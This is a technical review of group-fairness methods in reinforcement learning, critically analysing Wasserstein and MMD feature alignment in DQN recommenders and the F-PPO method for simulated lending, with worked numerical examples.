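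Jian Shen and Weinan Zhang, two of Chi's co-authors, had developed this procedure with Shen's earlier team for domain adaptation, which means training a classifier on labelled data from one source to work on unlabelled data from another. Shen's team preferred the gradient penalty to the older technique of clipping the critic's weights, which leaves part of the network's capacity unused and can make gradients vanish or explode. They trained the critic for several steps before each update of the extractor, and switched the penalty off during that update. Otherwise the extractor could lower the objective by moving features to places where the critic's slope is wrong. Chi and colleagues write the penalty as a function of the critic's parameters alone, which has the same effect.

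The weight of 10 is a convention. *Bringing Generative Learning to Representation Learning* (2025) uses the same penalty with a weight of 1 and five critic updates per encoder update. The weight β affects the estimate of W1 because the critic's slope can still exceed 1 under the penalty. Suppose there is one feature, the groups' averages differ by Δ, and the critic is a straight line with slope k. The critic then maximises kΔ − β(k − 1)², and the best slope is 1 + Δ/(2β). In the two-state example, where Δ is 0.27, a weight of 10 overstates W1 by about 1% and a weight of 1 by about 14%. If Δ were 10, a weight of 10 would overstate it by 50%.

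In each alignment step, DQN-WASS updates only the extractor of the group with the higher return and holds the other fixed. Chi and colleagues chose this rule to keep training stable and to do less harm to the group with the lower return. The rule spares the lower-return group the immediate effects of alignment but does not improve that group's position. The update makes the higher-return group's features resemble those of the lower-return group. If group 0's credit scores are 40 points higher, for instance, its extractor could learn to subtract 40 points. A lender with a single cut-off would then refuse some members of group 0 whom it used to approve.

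### The MMD version

DQN-MMD needs no critic. It computes an unbiased estimate of the squared MMD from the average similarities within and between batches:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MMD}}=\frac{\sum_{i\ne i'}k(z_0^i,z_0^{i'})}{N_0(N_0-1)}+\frac{\sum_{j\ne j'}k(z_1^j,z_1^{j'})}{N_1(N_1-1)}-\frac{2}{N_0N_1}\sum_{i,j}k(z_0^i,z_1^j).$$

The first two sums leave out each sample's similarity to itself, which is always 1 and would inflate the similarity within each group. Leaving it out makes very little difference for the batches of 10,000 that Chi and colleagues list in their settings. The estimate can fall slightly below zero when the groups are very close.

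The MMD penalty combines Gaussian kernels with eight bandwidths (0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10) because, according to the paper, nobody knows how to choose the best kernel. The mixture provides some signal over a wide range of distances, but most of its numerical value may come from kernels that provide no signal. Suppose that the features are 1 for high and 0 for low, and that all eight kernels have equal weight. The squared MMD between the groups is then 0.79, and the five smallest bandwidths contribute 92% of it. These five kernels give features 0.9 apart a similarity of practically zero, the same as features one unit apart, so they give the extractor almost no gradient. Nearly all of the useful gradient comes from the bandwidth of 1.

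In both versions, the features have no fixed unit, a weakness that would not arise with real states. If both extractors multiply their features by 0.1 and the Q-network's first layer multiplies its weights by 10, every recommendation stays the same, but W1 falls by 90%. The squared eight-kernel MMD falls less, from 0.79 to 0.62, because its small bandwidths begin to respond at the new scale. Updating one extractor at a time also helps, because shrinking group 0's features alone would raise W1 from 0.27 to 0.43.

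### A separate policy for each group

Chi and colleagues also built a variant around their second bound, Theorem C.1, which compares occupancy measures and does not need a shared policy. It uses deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), in which an actor network proposes an action and a Q-network evaluates it. Because a recommender has thousands of possible actions, they used a form of DDPG called the Wolpertinger policy. The actor outputs a point in a continuous space, and the Q-network picks the best real item near it. Each group has its own actor, Q-network and extractor.

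The alignment step in this variant is meant to match states and actions together, but it again updates only the extractors. The buffers record past actions, so unless the extractors also transform the actions, updating them cannot change how often each group received each action. In the lending example, the lender approves everybody in high and half of those in low, so it approves 86% of group 0's applications and 72.5% of group 1's. If a change of action adds 1 to the distance, the distance between the occupancy measures cannot fall below 0.135, however well the state features match. Chi and colleagues found this variant less stable to train than the DQN versions, and it takes more computation because it trains two policies.

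### What the alignment gradient leaves out

The extractor's parameters ψ influence the measured distance in two ways. They determine which feature each state receives. Because the Q-network reads those features, they also influence its decisions, and through them the states that people reach. For group 0, the derivative of the critic's average value is therefore

$$\nabla_\psi\sum_s\mu_0(s)\,c(f_0(s))=\sum_s\mu_0(s)\,\nabla_\psi c(f_0(s))+\sum_s\big[\nabla_\psi\mu_0(s)\big]\,c(f_0(s)).$$

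An alignment step computes only the first sum. It treats a batch of recorded states as fixed data and changes the features that the extractor assigns to them. The second sum describes how the groups' real states would change in response, and estimating it would require a different kind of update, such as a policy gradient with the critic's output as a reward. This is harder in DQN because a small change in the features usually leaves the highest-valued action the same, so the greedy policy stays fixed until it switches abruptly to another action.

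The groups' features can match even when their states differ. In the earlier example with two inescapable states, group 0 earns 1 per step and group 1 earns nothing. If $f_0$ and $f_1$ map the two states to the same feature, both W1 and MMD between the features are zero, but the groups are still in different states and the gap is still 10.

The theorem still holds in this example because its bound includes a reward term. The two groups earn rewards of 1 and 0 for the same feature, so the largest difference in rewards is 1 and the bound is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Chi and colleagues dropped this term by assuming that the groups have approximately equal rewards. That assumption may be reasonable for real states, but group-specific extractors can make it false for features.

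The credit-score example shows the same shift more gradually. If group 0's scores are 40 points higher and each point adds 0.01 to the reward, the distance term is 0.4, and the bound on the gap and the real gap are both 4. Once $f_0$ subtracts 40 points, the feature distributions match, so the distance term is zero. But group 0 now earns 0.4 more than group 1 at every feature, so the reward term is 0.4, and the bound and the real gap are both still 4.

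An extractor can also lower the distance by swapping labels. In the example where groups 0 and 1 have visitation shares of 0.72 and 0.45 in the high state, suppose both extractors start by mapping high to 1 and low to 0. Group 0 has the higher return, so the alignment step changes $f_0$. If $f_0$ now maps high to 0 and low to 1, group 0's share at feature 1 falls from 0.72 to 0.28. Group 1's share stays at 0.45, so W1 drops from 0.27 to 0.17. The table assumes that the lender approves everybody with feature 1 and half of those with feature 0, and that visits to the two states stay the same.

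| | Reward term | Policy term | Distance term | Bound on the gap | Real gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| After, measured on features | 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 11.7 | 2.7 |
| After, measured on real states | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 12.7 | 2.7 |

The last row shows that the argument fails even with real states. The groups share a Q-network, but it now receives different features for the same state, so it treats a person in the high state differently depending on their group. In effect there are two policies, which brings back the policy term that Chi and colleagues removed by sharing the network.

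### Why prediction errors matter

Han Zhao, another of Chi's co-authors, had already published a similar warning about domain adaptation in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019). The paper begins with an extractor that gives every input the same feature, which makes any distance between the two domains zero but leaves the feature useless. In the main example, the extractor keeps the information within each domain. One domain is spread evenly over the interval from −1 to 0, with label 1 in the upper half, and the other over 1 to 2, with label 1 in the *lower* half. A classifier that outputs 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is perfect on both. If an extractor adds 1 to the first domain and subtracts 1 from the second, their distributions match exactly on the interval from 0 to 1. But each point now needs opposite labels in the two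 domains, so any classifier's error rates on them add up to 1.

Chi's method has an advantage over domain adaptation here because its Q-network learns from both groups' rewards. Domain adaptation uses no labels from the second domain, so nothing in training reveals the mistake. If the same feature leads to a reward of 1 in one group and 0 in the other, the Q-network cannot predict both correctly, and the resulting error pushes the extractors apart again in the next model update.

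A network that predicts rewards from features with the same distribution in both groups must predict the same average reward for both. If the real averages are 0.72 and 0.45, its average errors for the two groups must add up to at least 0.27. Matched features alone are therefore weak evidence that the groups have similar average rewards, but they would be good evidence if the predictions were also accurate for both groups. A useful test of DQN-WASS or DQN-MMD would report each group's prediction error along with the distance between the groups' features.

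A more direct solution is to include rewards and transitions in the distance itself. Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*, do this with a distance that is small only if two people earn similar rewards and then move to similar states. For person i in one group and person j in the other, under a given policy, it satisfies

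$$d(i,j)=|\bar r_i-\bar r_j|+\gamma\,W_1^{d}(P_i,P_j),$$

where $\bar r_i$ and $\bar r_j$ are their expected rewards and $P_i$ and $P_j$ their distributions over next states. W1 uses d itself as the distance between those states. In the example with two inescapable states, this gives d = 1 + 0.9d, so d is 10, exactly the gap in returns. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues prove that the difference between two people's long-term values never exceeds d.

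Their training method reduces d by adding a learned correction to the reward and by changing what the decision-maker observes, as a bank would by overriding an applicant's credit score. These changes don't alter the real dynamics, so people's real states can change only through the decisions of the policy trained on the corrected rewards and observations.

### How alignment can still affect behaviour

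Aligning the groups' features affects decisions because the Q-network chooses actions from those features. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes the equivalent effect in classification, where two domains that have the same feature distribution and share a classifier also have the same distribution of predictions. Similarly, groups with the same feature distribution receive each action from the Q-network equally often.

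For a lender, matched features therefore imply equal approval rates, averaged over the states in the samples. Liu and colleagues showed that requiring equal approval rates can lower the average credit score of the group it is meant to protect, and feature alignment could have the same effect. Updating only the higher-return group's extractor makes this harm less likely, at least at first, because it equalises approval rates by changing decisions about group 0 instead of approving riskier borrowers in group 1. However, later model updates retrain the shared Q-network and both extractors, and may change decisions about either group.

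Alignment could also reduce the gap in returns when one group has much less data, because similar features let the Q-network apply to that group what it has learned from the other. This effect has little to do with the theorem, but it is the kind of transfer for which Shen and colleagues designed their method. Transfer could improve recommendations for the smaller group even if the two groups' histories remained quite different, but it may not help both groups equally. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) warns that a learned representation may predict better in the domain that supplied the labels than in the other one.

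In both cases, the alignment loss does not measure whether the new decisions have brought the real states closer together. After the system acts on the new features, the next batch of experience will reflect the result, but the next alignment step can again reduce the distance by relabelling.

### Old and undiscounted samples

The theorem concerns the discounted distribution of states that people visit under the *current* policy. Algorithm 1 does not specify where the alignment step gets its samples, but Chi and colleagues' notation for the feature distributions includes the symbol for the buffers, which suggests that the samples come from the buffers. If so, their distribution differs from the theorem's in two ways.

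The first difference is the age of the experiences. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) explains that a buffer's size determines the age of the oldest policy whose experiences it holds. Chi and colleagues use a buffer of 200,000 experiences and lower ε from 1.0 to 0.1 over 160 steps. They also list a "sample batch size" of 1,000 without giving a unit. If each group adds 1,000 experiences per iteration and ε falls once per iteration, then at iteration 200 the buffer still holds every experience since the start, and on average 46% of the actions in it were random, compared with 10% under the current policy. If the batch size means 1,000 users with 32 recommendations each, the buffer replaces its contents every six or seven iterations and the problem nearly disappears.

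Drawing more samples from recent experience would reduce the mismatch. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) analyses this choice for estimating a policy's value. Recent data usually covers the current policy better and can speed up learning, but uniform sampling from the whole buffer gives the best statistical accuracy in the limit. The case for recent data is probably stronger for alignment, because old samples describe the states the groups used to visit.

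The second difference is that uniform sampling from a buffer produces undiscounted state frequencies, even when all the data comes from the current policy. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points this out and proves that the mismatch between the discounted and undiscounted frequencies shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ as γ approaches 1.

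The effect is small in the two-state example. Over 32 steps, uniform sampling gives shares of about 0.78 and 0.48 in the high state instead of 0.72 and 0.45, and W1 is 0.29 instead of 0.27. The effect can be much larger if the groups differ mainly at the start. Suppose group 0 is in the high state and group 1 in the low state for the first five steps, and both are in the high state from then on. With γ = 0.9, the discounted W1 is about 0.41, but uniform sampling over 32 steps gives 0.16. Someone who cares about long-term outcomes may prefer the undiscounted figure, but the theorem's bound does not apply to it.

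A designer could correct this by weighting each sample by $\gamma^t$, where t is its step in the episode. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier method that does this for policy updates. The weighting requires each sample's step number, which the experiences stored in Algorithm 1 do not include, and it gives late steps very little weight. The correction also depends on γ, which Chi and colleagues do not list among their settings, so anyone reproducing the experiments would have to look for it in the code released with the paper.

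### Knowing the group at decision time

Because each group has its own extractor, the system needs a person's group as an input for every decision. Two people with identical histories but different groups can receive different recommendations. This may be acceptable for films, but it is a serious obstacle in lending. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from basing credit decisions on race or sex.

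Many other methods have the same requirement. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* gives each group its own policy. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues assume that the decision-maker can observe group membership and that membership never changes during training. They defend the assumption by citing earlier findings that hiding group membership from a system does little to make the system fair, since other features often reveal the group.

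A single extractor for both groups would avoid the problem, because only training would need group labels. It would also rule out the relabelling in the examples above, since the same real state would always produce the same feature. The extractor could reduce the distance only by giving different states similar features, for instance by merging high and low. That would discard information that the Q-network needs to predict returns for either group, so the model updates would counteract it more strongly.

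## Results on film and book recommendation

Chi and colleagues tested their method in simulated film and book recommendation. More frequent alignment narrowed the gap in returns between groups but lowered the overall return. The better-off group's return must therefore have fallen, while the worse-off group's may or may not have risen.

### A simulator built from ratings

The film data come from MovieLens-1M, which contains a million ratings, from 1 to 5, of about 4,000 films by more than 6,000 users. The book data come from Book-Crossing, which contains more than a million ratings, from 0 to 10, of 271,000 books by about 278,000 readers. Chi and colleagues ran three experiments, which divided MovieLens users by gender, MovieLens users at age 45, and Book-Crossing readers at age 35. They removed films with fewer than 64 ratings, books with fewer than 32 and readers with fewer than 16. They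 also cut one group's data to a tenth, to imitate a service on which one group is much smaller, but they do not say which group.

About 96% of the possible user-film pairs in MovieLens have no rating, so a recommender in training will often suggest a film that the user never rated. The simulator fills in the missing ratings by matrix completion, which predicts them from patterns in the existing ones. The reward is the rating, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so most of the rewards available to the system are predictions.

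Each episode consists of 32 recommendations to one user, with no item repeated. A recurrent neural network summarises the items so far, their ratings and nine statistics about the user, such as the number of positive ratings. The state combines the network's output with the latest values of those nine statistics, giving a vector of 88 numbers for films and 98 for books. Chi and colleagues trained on 80% of the users and tested on the other 20%. The system has no data on a test user at the start, so it first recommends an item that was popular in training. Training lasted 400 iterations, and the results are averages over five random seeds.

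In the simulator as described, a user's rating of a film does not depend on earlier recommendations. The setting therefore lacks the feedback that makes lending a long-term problem, where a default lowers the borrower's credit score. The state records what the system has learned about the user. Everyone starts with an empty history, and the groups' states diverge because their members rate items differently and then receive different recommendations.

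The ratings are also the rewards, so the assumption that both groups have the same reward function is doubtful here. Suppose men and women with identical histories differ by half a star, on average, in how they rate one film, which is 0.25 on the rescaled range. The theorem's reward term is the largest such difference, and if returns are undiscounted, the bound multiplies it by the 32 steps of the episode, which gives 8. The graphs of the gender gap only go up to 5, so the bound would be too loose to explain the results even if the states matched perfectly.

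### More alignment, less disparity and lower returns

Chi and colleagues label each strength of alignment with the ratio of alignment steps to model updates, so 1:5 means one alignment step for every five model updates. The settings table lists ten updates per iteration. If these are model updates, a full run has 4,000 of them, with 4,000 alignment steps at 1:1, 2,000 at 1:2 and 800 at 1:5.

Chi and colleagues report that more frequent alignment reduced both the return disparity and the total return in all three experiments. They write in the abstract that alignment closes the gap "while maintaining the performance of policies", but state in the results and limitations sections that reducing the gap lowered performance.

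The paper presents the results as learning curves and gives no table of final values, so the ranges below are approximate readings from the axes of those graphs. They indicate the scale of the results, not each method's final value. The conversions to ratings assume that the total return is an undiscounted average per user.

| Experiment | Total return | Equivalent average rating | Return disparity | Equivalent gap per item |
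|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, gender | 5 to 22.5 | 3.3 to 4.4 stars | 0 to 5 | up to 0.31 stars |
| MovieLens, age | 5 to 22.5 | 3.3 to 4.4 stars | 0 to 2.5 | up to 0.16 stars |
| Book-Crossing, age | −20 to −12 | 1.9 to 3.1 out of 10 | 0 to 2 | up to 0.31 points |

The assumption about discounting is plausible. When γ is 0.9, the worst possible return over 32 steps is about −9.7, well above the range plotted for Book-Crossing, so either the plotted returns are undiscounted or γ is closer to 1.

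The gaps are small for any single recommendation. A disparity of 5 means that one group rates each film about a third of a star lower than the other. The Book-Crossing returns are strangely low for a system that tries to recommend books people like. In the public data, a rating of 0 means that a reader interacted with a book but did not rate it. If Chi and colleagues kept those zeros, the simulator treated unrated books as if they had received the lowest possible rating, and part of the satisfaction gap between younger and older readers may reflect a difference in how often they leave ratings.

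Sampling noise could also inflate the measured disparity. MovieLens-1M has 4,331 men and 1,709 women. If the tenfold cut applied to women and came before the split, only about 34 women would be in the test set. If users' returns had a standard deviation of 5 (an invented but reasonable figure), the women's average would have a standard error of about 0.9. Because disparity is an absolute value, two groups with no real difference would still show an average gap of about 0.7. Running five seeds would not remove this error if every seed used the same test users. The noise matters less when comparing methods on the same users, so the downward trend is more credible than the exact size of any remaining gap.

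### Which group's return changed

Chi and colleagues plot the total return and the absolute disparity, but not each group's return. Some of the missing information can be recovered with algebra. Let η be the average return over all users, D the disparity, and p the worse-off group's share of users. Then

$$\eta_{\text{better}}=\eta+pD,\qquad \eta_{\text{worse}}=\eta-(1-p)D.$$

If η and D both fall, $\eta_{\text{better}}$ must fall, so the reported trend means that alignment made recommendations worse for the group that had been better off. This is expected from DQN-WASS, which changes only that group's extractor in each alignment step.

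The worse-off group gains only if (1 − p) times the fall in disparity is larger than the fall in total return, where p is that group's share of users. The table uses invented numbers in which total return drops from 18 to 17 and disparity from 4 to 1, and only p varies.

| Worse-off group's share | Its return | Better-off group's return |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.4 → 16.1 | 18.4 → 17.1 |
| 50% | 16.0 → 16.5 | 20.0 → 17.5 |
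| 90% | 17.6 → 16.9 | 21.6 → 17.9 |

The same pair of curves could therefore result from a real improvement for a small disadvantaged group or a loss for everybody. Readers can't tell which happened because the paper doesn't state which group was ahead, which group's data was cut, or whether "total return" weights the groups by size. For gender, the group whose data was cut would be about 4% of users if it was the women and 20% if it was the men. Whatever the weights are, readers can still tell that the worse-off group has lost if the total return falls by more than the disparity does.

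The whole pattern might also arise only because alignment makes the features less informative, which would worsen recommendations for both groups. A system that recommends at random would leave only the difference in the groups' average ratings, which might be smaller than the gap under a well-trained system. Plain DQN's total return passes through lower values early in training, so its disparity at those points can be compared with that of an aligned system with the same total return. If plain DQN's disparity were as low, stopping training early would reduce disparity as much as alignment does.

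Other researchers report each group's outcomes separately. In the simulated lending experiments of Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues, a classifier that maximises profit approves 92% of the applicants who would repay in the advantaged group and 32% in the disadvantaged group. Adding a constraint to equalise these rates changes them to 83% and 73%. The disadvantaged group gains 41 percentage points while the advantaged group loses 9, which readers could not tell from the drop in the gap from 60 points to 10.

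*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) plots each group's average reward against the total as its fairness requirement tightens. In its small test problem, the total falls as the groups' rewards converge, until they are all equal. Return parity can be met just by making the better-off group worse off, but this paper's requirement cannot, because it sets a minimum reward for every group.

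### W1 against MMD

Chi and colleagues found that DQN-MMD trained more stably than DQN-WASS, with slightly higher returns and slightly higher disparities on average. The difference in stability is plausible, since DQN-WASS also has to train a critic, but the paper supports it with the shape of the curves and gives no measure of variation between seeds.

The other difference, that DQN-MMD has higher returns and higher disparities, is weak evidence about which distance is better, because a weaker penalty would also produce it. The same update ratio does not give the two methods equally strong penalties, partly because the squared MMD weakens as the groups converge. DQN-MMD at 1:1 may therefore perform like DQN-WASS with less frequent penalty updates.

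A fairer comparison would plot return against disparity for every setting of both methods, to show whether either has a higher return at the same disparity. In *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023) similarly plot average reward against average bias to compare their method with three others. Without such a plot, the experiments give a practical reason to try MMD first, because it is easier to train, but no evidence that it achieves a better trade-off.

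The less stable DDPG variant showed the same overall pattern at ratios of 1:2, 1:5 and 1:10.

### What the feature plots show

To explain why the disparity fell, Chi and colleagues plotted the estimated MMD between the groups during training in the MovieLens gender experiment. The estimate was smaller when alignment was more frequent. Since the alignment step minimises this quantity, a falling curve confirms that the optimisation works, but the curve would look much the same if the extractors had only relabelled the groups' states.

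Chi and colleagues also used principal component analysis (PCA), which projects points onto the few directions in which they vary most. In the plots, the two groups' representations overlap more under DQN-MMD than under plain DQN. They take this as a sign that the visited states are aligned, consistent with their theorem. Using PCA weakens this evidence further, because two groups can overlap in the directions of greatest variation and still be easy to separate in another direction. Each network also has its own features, so the two plots do not share a scale.

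The return curves are better evidence that behaviour changed, since a user's simulated ratings depend on what the system recommends, but they do not show that the groups' histories became more alike. Chi and colleagues could have tested that directly by measuring MMD between the groups' 88-number states, using the same encoder and kernel for every method. A simpler check would compare which films each group received before and after alignment. Either test would show whether the fall in disparity is connected to the theorem or had another cause.

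### Missing baselines and later comparisons

The only working baseline was plain DQN. Chi and colleagues also adapted constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which improves a policy while keeping an expected cost below a limit, but its training did not converge and they left out the results. They suspect it failed because CPO is designed for a cost that is a fixed function of state and action, whereas the gap in rewards between two groups changes at each step.

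Constraining the gap directly may still be practical despite this failure. In simulated lending, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm, with an added constraint on the difference in returns between groups. The difference in approval rates among applicants who would repay fell from 0.54 to 0.25, but results varied much more between runs than with unconstrained PPO. Lending with two groups and a credit score is also a far easier problem than choosing among thousands of films, so this result is only limited evidence that the method would work for film recommendation.

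A simpler baseline is also missing. Chi and colleagues had cut one group's data tenfold, so part of the disparity may come from having too few examples of that group. Sampling that group more often during training would address this without measuring any distance between distributions. If it closed as much of the gap while reducing returns less, there would be little reason to use alignment in this setting.

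No independent replication of these experiments appears to have been published, nor any later comparison that includes Chi's DQN-WASS or DQN-MMD. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues test seven other methods on lending, and Xu and colleagues compare their method only with variants of PPO. Xu and colleagues also object that return parity can add up rates round by round, so that one applicant in a quiet round counts as much as a hundred in a busy one. This objection does not apply to the film and book experiments, because every user receives exactly one recommendation at each step.

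Later work has taken up the formulation more than the algorithm. *What Hides behind Unfairness?* (2024) cites the work among papers that model each group as its own decision process, and argues that the sources of inequality in such models remain unclear. According to *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), most research on long-term fairness in recommendation concerns items, such as whether less popular products get enough exposure, and relatively little concerns users. Few research groups would therefore have had an experiment suited to using DQN-WASS or DQN-MMD as a baseline.

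Chi and colleagues tested their released code with Python 3.6 and PyTorch 1.9. Its documentation contains no numerical results to check a new run against. The training loop already uses each group's returns to decide which group's extractor to update, so anyone repeating the experiments could record them separately.

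## A Wasserstein term in policy updates for simulated loans, incident monitoring and vaccination

Chi and colleagues aligned features that a network could relabel without changing anybody's situation. Hu, Lear and Zhang (2023), in *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*, avoid that problem by measuring W1 between the groups' simulated credit scores and adding its change to the policy update. Their method, fair proximal policy optimisation (F-PPO), produced smaller long-term gaps than the methods it was compared with in simulations of lending, incident monitoring and vaccination. But the W1 term may not be the cause, because its value depends mostly on who happens to apply next under the reported loan settings. The experiments also do not separate its effect from that of a second component, which overrides some of the policy's decisions.

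### Why equal scores make equal treatment easier

Hu and colleagues define long-term fairness as a state in which the groups' features have equal distributions, and short-term fairness as equal treatment of the groups in recent decisions. They want short-term fairness throughout training and use, since the law may require it, and long-term fairness by the end.

They justify W1 by proving that it limits the gap in approval rates (the demographic-parity gap). Let h(x) be the probability of approving an applicant with features x, and let $l_h$ be its Lipschitz constant. Then $h/l_h$ is 1-Lipschitz, so it is one of the functions over which W1 takes its maximum. Writing $\mathbb{E}_0$ and $\mathbb{E}_1$ for averages over the two groups,

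$$\big|\mathbb{E}_0[h]-\mathbb{E}_1[h]\big| = l_h\,\Big|\mathbb{E}_0\Big[\frac{h}{l_h}\Big]-\mathbb{E}_1\Big[\frac{h}{l_h}\Big]\Big|\le l_h\,W_1.$$

In the two-state example, the lender approves everyone in the high state and half of those in the low state, so $l_h$ is 0.5. W1 is 0.27, which gives a bound of 0.135 on the gap in approval rates. The actual rates are 86% and 72.5%, so the gap equals the bound.

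The second bound concerns equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates among people who would repay. Let g(x) be the probability of repaying, with Lipschitz constant $l_g$. Hu and colleagues assume that g is the same function for both groups and that both groups have the same overall repayment rate, P(y). The approval rate among group c's repayers is then $\mathbb{E}_c[hg]/P(y)$. Because h and g both lie between 0 and 1, their product has a Lipschitz constant of at most $l_h+l_g$, and the equal-opportunity gap is at most

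$$\frac{l_h+l_g}{P(y)}\,W_1.$$

The bound does not require equal repayment rates. This matters in the loan simulation because one group starts with lower scores, and people with low scores default more often. Let T be the approval rate among group 1's repayers, $p_0$ group 0's repayment rate, and $f=g\,(h-T)$. The average of f is zero in group 1, by the definition of T, and $p_0$ times the equal-opportunity gap in group 0. Since f has a Lipschitz constant of at most $l_h+l_g$, the same bound holds with $p_0$ in place of P(y). If 90% of borrowers repay in high and 60% in low, this bound is 0.26 and the true gap is 0.12.

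A more serious limitation is that both bounds cover only decision rules that ignore group membership, while F-PPO's policy takes the group as an input. It could set a different cut-off for each group, so approval rates could differ even if W1 were zero and the groups had identical score distributions.

### Changing the advantage

F-PPO builds on PPO, which estimates each action's advantage: how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. PPO then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. To prevent large jumps, it maximises

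$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(r_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε.

Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, had already added fairness terms to the advantage. Their method, A-PPO, takes any measure of unfairness Δ and uses

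$$\beta_0A_t+\beta_1\min(0,\ \omega-\Delta_t)+\beta_2\min(0,\ \Delta_t-\Delta_{t+1}),$$

with the last term active only when Δ is above a tolerance ω. The middle term penalises unfairness that is already too high, and the last one penalises any further increase. If Δ depends only on the state before the decision, the middle term is the same for every action and cancels out of the average policy gradient. Valdrighi and colleagues ran into this when they penalised differences in the groups' ability to repay, which a decision can change only at the next step. They therefore penalised the next step's disparity instead.

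F-PPO keeps the comparison between consecutive steps and adds a bonus for improvement. It replaces the advantage with $A_t+\lambda R_t$, where $R_t$ depends on the change in W1 and on whether the short-term gap exceeds a threshold δ.

| | W1 falls by x | W1 rises by x |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term gap at most δ | R = +x | R = 0 |
| Short-term gap above δ | R = 0 | R = −x |

Hu and colleagues describe this as leaving the advantage unchanged when the two kinds of fairness conflict. But the rule depends on the size of the short-term gap, not on whether that gap is growing or shrinking, so a decision that widens both gaps goes unpenalised as long as the short-term gap stays within δ.

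### Overriding decisions to keep the short-term gap small

Hu and colleagues added "action massaging" because they doubted that a term in the advantage would enforce short-term fairness at every step. After the policy picks an action, this method looks for an alternative that would leave a smaller short-term gap. It switches to the alternative only if the policy's probabilities for the two actions differ by less than a threshold τ. The policy then learns from the switched action.

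With only two actions, approve and refuse, this is meant to restrict switches to decisions that the policy made with a probability close to 50%. In the loan experiment, however, τ is zero up to iteration 17 and then grows as $\tau = 1-0.985^{\,i-17}$ at iteration i. By iteration 63, massaging can switch any decision whose probability was between 25% and 75%. By iteration 350, the last one that Hu and colleagues plot, the range is 0.3% to 99.7%, so the threshold excludes almost no decisions, even ones that the policy made with high probability.

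Hu's 2023 doctoral dissertation, *Towards Long-term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, which also covers F-PPO, gives the formula for the short-term gap in lending. For each group, it divides the number of successful loans by the number of applicants who would repay, and takes the difference between the groups. That denominator includes refused applicants, and a real bank never observes whether they would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues measured the effect of this missing information on Yu's algorithm in another lending simulation. The average equal-opportunity gap was 0.05 with full information, but 0.37 when the algorithm had repayment data only for approved applicants, almost the same as plain PPO's 0.38.

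Massaging needs even more information. Approving an applicant who would default changes neither number in the formula, so choosing the fairer action requires knowing in advance whether the current applicant will repay. This information is available in a simulation but not to a bank. The W1 term doesn't require it because it uses only credit scores.

### One step in the loan simulation

At each step of the loan simulation, one person applies, equally likely to come from either group. If the bank approves the loan and the borrower repays, the simulator moves "a small portion of mass" in that group's score distribution up one level. A default moves it down one level, and a refusal leaves the distribution unchanged. The bank's reward is the change in its profit.

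Hu and colleagues compute W1 from the scores of the last 300 applicants, with λ = 1 and δ = 0.05. For whole-number scores, W1 is the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' cumulative shares. The table gives an invented example with four score levels and 150 applicants from each group.

| Score | Group 0 | Group 1 | Group 0, cumulative | Group 1, cumulative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
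| 1 | 15 | 45 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 30 | 45 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 45 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 60 | 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

W1 is 0.70, which is also the difference between the average scores of 3.0 and 2.3.

Suppose the bank decides on one more application and the window moves forward. The oldest applicant, who drops out, belongs to group 0 and has a score of 4. The next person to apply also belongs to group 0 and has a score of 2. Group 0's average falls by 2/150, so W1 falls by 0.013. If the short-term gap is at most 0.05, F-PPO adds 0.013 to the advantage of the decision the bank has just made, whether the bank approved or refused the application and whichever group that applicant belonged to.

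### How much of the credit belongs to the decision

A decision does influence the next window, because it changes the distribution that the next applicant comes from. Hu and colleagues do not say how much mass a loan moves. If it moves 1%, a repaid loan to a member of group 1 raises that group's average score by 0.01 and lowers the W1 between the full populations by 0.01. But the next window contains only one new applicant, who has a 50% chance of belonging to group 1 and would be one of about 150 members of that group in the window. The expected fall in the measured W1 is therefore 0.5 × 0.01/150, or about 0.00003.

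With the scores in the table, random arrivals and departures change W1 by about 0.01 in a typical step, roughly 300 times the effect of the loan. PPO reduces this noise by averaging over many decisions, but it would take about 90,000 similar decisions to bring the standard error down to the size of the loan's effect.

The rest of the loan's effect appears over the next 299 steps, as the window fills with applicants from the changed population. F-PPO never credits the decision with this later effect, because R covers only one step and enters the advantage directly. Adding the change in W1 to the *reward* would help, because PPO estimates advantages from discounted future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, the decision would get about 95 times as much credit, while the noise would grow only about sevenfold.

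Yu and colleagues compared these two places for a fairness penalty, but used other measures of unfairness. Penalising the advantage worked better in their harder incident-monitoring task. The difference was smaller in lending, and in vaccination the two versions were equally fair. Their results don't show which is better for W1, where the delay comes from the sliding window.

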